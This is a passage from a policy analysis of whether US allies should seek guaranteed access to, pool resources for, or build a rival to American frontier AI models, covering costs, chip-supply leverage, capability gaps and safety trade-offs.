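An old model stays available, but its value as insurance falls as newer ones overtake it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing future models, for example if someone used a published model to attack Chinese interests. Washington's November rule on data centers also makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, which could slow development of the models that American allies want as a fallback.

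### Access, ownership or pooling

The June cutoff also intensified an argument about what allies should seek. One group wants guaranteed access to American models. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney argues that Australia could not build a competitive frontier model and should instead persuade Washington to give trusted allies priority. It points out that France, Japan, South Korea and several other countries have invested billions in AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models.

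The USSC also suggests tiers of access, with the most powerful models reserved for security agencies and vetted organizations. Independent experts would examine reported jailbreaks so that governments would block a model only on good evidence. Those rules would probably have spared allies the June cutoff. But the USSC cites Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, who expects American licensing to be informal, without consistent rules. Under such a system, priority access would be discretionary, and the next administration could withdraw it.

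Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes that allies offer something valuable in return for access. Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, describes a version in which America would build the models and Europe would supply the factories where companies use them. In another proposal, a scenario called Europe 2031, European governments would offer American cloud companies energy and easier data center permits in exchange for guaranteed access.

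Caffarra calls this "a narrative of vassalage". A model that runs a factory would need to absorb the company's processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence. Once the factory depended on that model, its owner could not switch to another, and the American supplier could take most of the profit. Contracts would not prevent this for long, because circumstances change and enforcement is difficult. Caffarra thinks Europe made the same mistake when it trusted American search and app store companies to treat European businesses fairly.

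The nuclear cases give some support to Caffarra's view that bargaining power comes from having alternatives. Britain got little for its uranium in 1948, when it had no bomb. The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement has worked much better, and by then Britain had its own weapons, as well as bases the Americans wanted. But the 1958 agreement also suggests that an ally with alternatives can make a good access deal.

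Caffarra is less convincing on whether Europe needs the best American models. Open-weight models have narrowed the gap in many uses, and fears of economic ruin without American models may well be exaggerated. In cyberdefense, though, the tests of Kimi K3 show the remaining gap is large.

Brookings recommends a compromise in which middle powers share the expensive work of major training runs, computing centers and testing, but keep national control of how they use the results. Companies and governments would build their own applications on top. Brookings suggests starting with a few governments and companies around Noetra, and concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and defense, where buyers care who controls the system. The group would stay in Pax Silica and keep using American chips.

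Government purchasing would provide much of the financing. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and companies could borrow against firm public orders, as Airbus did with orders from its first airline customers. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital and a clear responsibility to deliver aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

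Other analysts also favor pooling but differ on what to pool. Chatham House criticizes middle powers for not combining their resources and suggests partnerships with laboratories such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller, more efficient models. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favors partnerships among countries with complementary strengths and considers full AI independence unattainable.

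Pooling would be hard to organize. Brookings wants no member to dominate and would require a supermajority for major financial decisions. Ariane succeeded under nearly the opposite arrangement, with France in charge. Brookings also thinks Washington might threaten to restrict chips. It admits that the plan needs several hundred billion dollars, while the available European and national programs could provide only tens of billions.

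Allies have taken small steps in this direction. Cohere is effectively acquiring Aleph Alpha, a leading German AI company, and Germany's Schwarz Group is investing in Cohere alongside the Canadian government. On 30 October Canada also joined EuroHPC, so its researchers and companies can apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful supercomputer in Germany. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called this "compute power no one can build alone" and was open to adding Canada's planned supercomputer to the network (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). None of these arrangements yet commits any two governments to train a frontier model together.

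## Would allies shut out of a state AI project build a rival?

Most AI programs that allies had under way in 2026 aimed well below the best American models. A state AI project that excluded allies for years would be a much harsher denial than an 18-day cutoff, and it could push them to start far larger programs. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that excluded allies might start a joint project of their own, and that Washington should include them partly to avoid this.

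### Belfield's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Allies would prefer to join a US-led project, paying part of the cost and contributing resources in return for access.
2. The United States needs some of those resources. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate the stages of production between American chip design and American data centers. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity.
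3. If Washington still refused, the allies could pool these resources in their own project and withhold them from the American one. Their project might then be competitive, and the American one would lose ground to China.
4. The US government wants a clear lead, so it should let its allies in.

Belfield has doubts about the third step. East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw, they would have to defend themselves or hope for British or French protection, and Belfield finds both unlikely. He calls a project without the United States "very much a second-best alternative", though one that might still give allies some leverage. The argument is therefore more about allies' bargaining power than about what they would build.

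Allies have usually preferred joining the American project to building a rival. In 1949 Britain offered to suspend its own bomb production in exchange for a share of American weapons, and in June 2026 it asked for an exemption during the first weekend of the cutoff. France is the main exception. De Gaulle turned down Polaris missiles because of the conditions attached.

The second step is only half right, because Washington still needs allied chipmakers but has less need of allied money than Belfield assumed. He thought cost-sharing would appeal to Washington because computing clusters might eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Allied chipmakers are hard to replace. Belfield points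 out that many stages of AI chip production have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59.

### How much computing power allies have

Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries such as Canada, France, Germany and Japan pool their computing power, researchers and data. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries that train one together can split a single training bill instead of each paying their own. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, and each country could pay for its own use.

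A memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the computing power available in October 2025. By its count, the United States had 1,079,000 H100 equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. The United States therefore had almost 14 times as much as those six allies.

The figures come from Epoch AI's database of computing clusters, so they cover only large installations that researchers had identified. They leave out South Korea, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, and they don't show how much of the hardware in allied countries belongs to American companies. They are also out of date. By mid-2026 a single American cluster, Colossus 2, had about 550,000 newer chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That is probably more computing power than the memo's total for the United States. The ratio is more reliable than the totals,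 because the memo also cites a broader estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and the EU about 5 percent.

Even 79,000 H100s are enough to train a large model. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California and New York law, in about 37 days. But Belfield expects that companies could be training models with 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would take the same chips about a century.

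New data centers would help allies build a rival. Five of the EU's planned gigafactories, with 100,000 chips each, would have more computing power than the United States had in the October 2025 count. But the first sites are not due until about mid-2028, and the chips would come from American companies.

Allies might be able to pool many leading researchers, but they would have to persuade those working in the United States to move. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That count includes people from other countries who now work in California, some of them from countries that might never join the project. A good salary might not be enough to attract them if the most interesting work was still in America.

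### What $500 billion would buy

In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June cutoff, Leicht (2026) estimates that a competitive allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht invites readers to take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work.

| Item | Cost over four years (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275 to 300 |
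| Payments to reduce political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting or taking over computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Power generation, grid improvements and electricity | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486 to 511 |

The largest item pays for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Each chip does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so together they would match roughly 7 million H100s, nearly 90 times the allied total in the October 2025 count. The price seems reasonable. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at almost $40 billion, so 5.5 gigawatts would cost about $220 billion. Leicht adds a premium because the project would have little experience building data centers and would be buying chips in a crowded market.

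Some of the smaller items don't add up so well. Data centers drawing 5.5 gigawatts would use about 48 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so Leicht's $3 billion for electricity would cover only one year, even at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, a low price for Europe, where industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. The $10 billion for 150 senior researchers is too high, since at $5 to $8 million a year each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. These errors are small compared with the total, and Leicht warns that the figures could be off by a lot.

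Abecassis and colleagues project much lower costs: $6.6 billion for the leading training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the leading cluster. A one-gigawatt data center already costs more than that projected cluster. Their figures also cover only one run and one cluster, whereas a laboratory needs computing power for experiments, failed attempts and the AI agents that now do much of its research. Leicht's figure is probably closer to the cost of staying competitive, and more spending would have to follow. Epoch AI has found that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, depending on the period.

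The likely members of a rival project could afford it. Leicht expects a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, whose combined economic output is roughly $25 trillion a year. Spending $125 billion a year would take about 0.5 percent of that, slightly more than Chessen and Martell's estimate of the Manhattan Project's share of American output. Most of the money would have to come from national governments, because the EU's own budget is only about €200 billion a year. So far Europe has offered up to €10 billion of public money for its AI gigafactories.

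Galileo cost about €10 billion, so Leicht's project would cost more than 40 times as much and would have to spend the money much faster. Galileo also cost three times its original estimate, and a similar overrun would bring the AI project's total to $1.5 trillion. Britain and France paid for their nuclear forces in stages over decades. An AI project could start small too, but Leicht argues that a small one would never reach the frontier.

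### What each side could withhold

The United States could stop an allied project most easily by blocking sales of advanced chips to it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, so the government could block the sales by requiring a license. It could also stop the project from using American coding agents. Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models to develop competing ones.

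The allies' best-known source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, which use extreme ultraviolet light. German companies make the optics for these machines, Japanese companies supply chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips themselves.

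These levers would take effect at different speeds. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, factories that already had them could keep making chips for some time, so the cutoff would mainly affect factories still under construction. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, the effect would come much sooner, since manufacturers need memory for every chip they finish. But South Korea depends on American troops for its defense, and it gave up its nuclear program in the 1970s partly because Washington threatened that relationship. South Korea may therefore be one of the allies least willing to use its lever, even though it has the fastest one. Taiwan is in much the same position.

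In Belfield's third step, allies would cut off supplies to the American chip industry, which would also damage their own project. That project would need Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia can't make them without TSMC, ASML's machines and Korean memory.

Leicht proposes that the coalition use the threat only for defense, restricting its exports only if Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to the project. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales, and the American government might decide that a European project it expected to fail was less dangerous than a broken supply chain. This is more plausible than using an embargo to force the Americans to share their models, because they would only have to keep selling. The threat would lose force if the project started to succeed, since the US government would then have more reason to accept the damage. The coalition would also be using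 its best bargaining asset to protect the project instead of to negotiate access.

### Why an ally might take a separate deal

The United States could undermine the coalition by offering just one member early access to its models, new data centers and an exemption from export controls. That ally would be choosing between a fairly certain benefit now and a share in an expensive project that might fail. Washington would offer the most to the first country to leave, because the coalition would still look strong. The remaining members would then have fewer resources and higher costs, which would give them more reason to leave too.

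Suppose a rival project needs six members and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing an American offer. If they decide independently, the chance that all six stay is 53 percent. At 80 percent each, it falls to 26 percent. Real governments would watch each other, so one departure could easily lead to others.

Leicht thinks Britain is the ally most likely to meet American conditions for such a deal, and asks whether it could be counted on to refuse. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join the coalition. Without them, it would have ASML and a large economy, but much less of the research talent and none of the Korean memory chips. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance so that they can't take it back if they leave. A government that left early would also lose its share of the company running the project, which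 would be worth a great deal if it succeeded.

A coalition can also break up without an American offer. The strongest member might leave to build alone after its partners have paid for the first data centers, as France left Italy and West Germany in 1958.

### A late bomb and a late AI model

Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the Americans, and France followed eight years later. Both bombs were still useful, because a bomb that can destroy a city is no less destructive when another country has a better one. Even France's early bombers, which were unlikely to reach Moscow, might have made Soviet leaders hesitate. Being late also mattered less than one might expect for Ariane and Galileo, since a rocket that arrives years late can still launch satellites.

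Some AI models remain just as useful after better ones appear. A model that translates documents well in 2026 will translate them equally well in 2028. But in cyberdefense, war and much of business, a model's usefulness depends on how it compares with an opponent's. For these uses, AI is more like fighter aircraft than atomic bombs. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI with generations of combat aircraft. A fairly small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger second-generation fleet, and the wider the gap, the less the older aircraft can compete.

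The size of the gap depends on how quickly the frontier moves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for METR, an organization that tests AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On largely software tasks, it is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, the frontier's time horizon will be 2^(L/3.6) times that of a developer L months behind.

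The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). After L months, reaching the same score therefore costs 13^(L/12) times less.

| Months behind | Frontier horizon compared with the follower's | Fall in the cost of using the follower's level of capability |
|---|---|---|
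| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.9-fold |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 3.6-fold |
| 12 | 10 times | 13-fold |
| 24 | 102 times | 169-fold |

Suppose allies start a project in December 2026 and match today's best public models two years later. Their model could handle tasks of about 27 hours. The best American model would handle tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. If Americans still sold their older models, allied businesses could buy the same performance as the allied model for less than a hundredth of its 2026 price. To have a frontier model by the end of 2028, as Leicht thinks might be possible, the project would have to match the American models of that year.

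Trends like these can break, and the time horizon may exaggerate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, for tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time, horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a serious objection to the claim that models can do a year's work, but it matters less for the gap between leader and follower, because their ratio doesn't change if everyone's estimates are too high by the same factor. Naam's other finding matters more for the gap, because it suggests that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If horizons doubled only every 7.2 months, a two-year lag would mean a tenfold gap.

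The leader may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably came from AI doing research. A developer without equally good research agents would then fall further behind even with the same number of chips.

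The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. An allied project, as one of those developers, would have to rediscover that information or hire people who knew it. Leicht considers hiring such people essential and calls it "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", but expects it to become less effective as laboratories share less internally.

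### How a trailing model could still help

Allies could start with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, improve it with their own data and run it on their own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computers to run such models for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, less than a thousandth of Leicht's budget. These computers would protect essential services if the United States cut off access.

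The supply of new open-weight models is less secure. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to policymakers. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep copies of the models they have lawfully obtained and the hardware to run them. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press developers to withhold future models as models become more dangerous, which would leave allies with old copies.

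Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten American companies less than they appear to, because new frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That is a good reason to buy American models while they are available. It doesn't apply to an ally that Washington has shut out, which would pay more for a Chinese or European model rather than have none.

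A slowdown at the frontier would help a late project much more. Woodward and Rogoyski think growth in frontier computing may already be slowing as power, money and data become scarcer. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model as good as today's would need an eighth of the computing power in two years. If American progress stopped for two years, an ally could catch up fairly cheaply. But METR's latest measurements show no sign of a pause, and a government that waited for one would fall behind if it never came.

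An ally might not need the best model for cyber defense. A model behind the frontier can sort security logs, check code and rank flaws by urgency, and most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. Woodward and Rogoyski consider such a model a minimum level of protection that does not make a defender equal to an attacker with a better one. An ally with an older model could therefore defend itself against ordinary criminals but still be vulnerable to a hostile state.

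A model a few months behind the frontier would be a poor rival to the best American models but a reasonable backup. Leicht sees little point in a project that deliberately stays that far behind, because its models couldn't replace the best American ones if the United States withheld them, and allies could simply buy the American ones if it didn't. This argument overlooks temporary cutoffs like the one in June, when access was neither permanently denied nor secure. An ally that loses its main supplier for three weeks would find a six-month-old model very useful. A backup also costs so much less than a rival that most excluded allies would probably choose one while they bargained for access.

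### Ways to avert a rival

Washington could give allies less reason to build a rival by offering them a share in its own project or a better guarantee of access to the results. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies, modeled partly on the program that developed the F-35 fighter. In that program, allies that paid more got more technology, a larger share of contracts and earlier deliveries.

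Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an organization modeled on Intelsat, the satellite network in which votes depended on investment. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training runs outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ operations, about what 79,000 H100s could do in a year, unless the project approved them.

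| | Belfield's partnership | Forethought's project | Guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US government, after consulting allies | The US alone on ordinary matters; a two-thirds vote on major ones | The US government and the developer, within the agreement |
| Location of computers | The United States | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Mostly the United States |
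| Separate allied projects | Could merge into the partnership | Allowed only below a limit or with approval | Allowed |
| Allies' main protection | They can withdraw | Votes, shared weights and shutdown switches | A legal promise |

The right to withdraw would protect allies mainly at the beginning. Once they had paid for American data centers and sent their best researchers there, they could still leave but might have little to take with them. An ally joining Belfield's partnership would be wise to ask for a copy of the results and an agreement that Congress had approved, given Britain's experience with Roosevelt's promises.

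Forethought's plan would give allies more power. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent between them, together just enough for a two-thirds majority. Other countries and companies would receive or buy the rest, though companies could not vote. The United States would still win every ordinary vote alone. In the early Intelsat, Comsat could block any decision, and France resented this enough to want its own satellites and rocket. Forethought's plan would not make France a founder, but it probably should, because the plan is meant to prevent a rival and France is the country most likely to build one.

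Woodward and Rogoyski favor negotiated access guarantees, combined with open-weight models and some shared regional computing. This would be the cheapest option for allies, most of whom have accepted dependence on American technology when the terms were tolerable. But a future American government could break the guarantees, which was also the weakness of the American assurances about GPS. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a letter from the commerce secretary, and an ally could also insist on running a copy of the model on its own soil. Washington would find a local copy much harder to grant, because the ally could keep using it after the two countries fell out.

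Forethought argues that allies' threats might not need to be very credible if they asked for little. By the same reasoning, an ally that can't build a rival might still get access on reasonable terms if refusing access would cause Washington enough trouble with chips, researchers or markets.

### Whether rival projects would make AI safer

The main safety argument against a rival is that competition makes it harder to slow down. Forethought wants one project to have at least a temporary monopoly because AI may begin to improve itself very quickly, and even a few months' pause could then be hugely valuable. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralized American project set risk limits beyond which development must stop, and be willing to give up racing if it can't build AGI safely. Its leaders would find this harder if another project were only three months behind.

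A second project would also create more opportunities for theft, because a new organization that quickly hired thousands of people across several countries would be difficult to secure. American officials would worry about this even in a joint project. Belfield notes that such discussions are still affected by the memory of Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the Manhattan Project as part of the British team and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

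A single national project could concentrate enormous power. Belfield warns that a government could misuse it to undermine democracy, and that other countries might respond by racing or threatening conflict. In Belfield's judgment, an allied project would be safer, more legitimate and more peaceful than a private or purely American one, but less secure than a national project and the least feasible option. Researchers at a separate allied project could provide another kind of check by testing American safety claims, and might find problems that a secret project had missed.

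It is unclear whether an allied project would be more careful. Abecassis and colleagues want it to concentrate on reliability and ethical behavior, and think this would attract researchers who distrust the large companies. Leicht wants to copy the structure and methods of the leading American laboratories because no others are known to work. A project that tried harder to catch up would have less time to work on reliability and ethical behavior.

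The effect of a rival project would also depend on how far behind it was. A rival that trailed by two years would put little pressure on the American project and do little to limit American power. One that was nearly level would do more of both. A monopoly among allies would not end the race, because China would still be competing unless it joined or agreed to limits.

Forethought proposes a way to provide the checks without a second project. Each founding government could shut down the project's data centers and would hold part of the encrypted weights. But Forethought acknowledges that the United States might not let foreign officials shut down the data centers, and suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.
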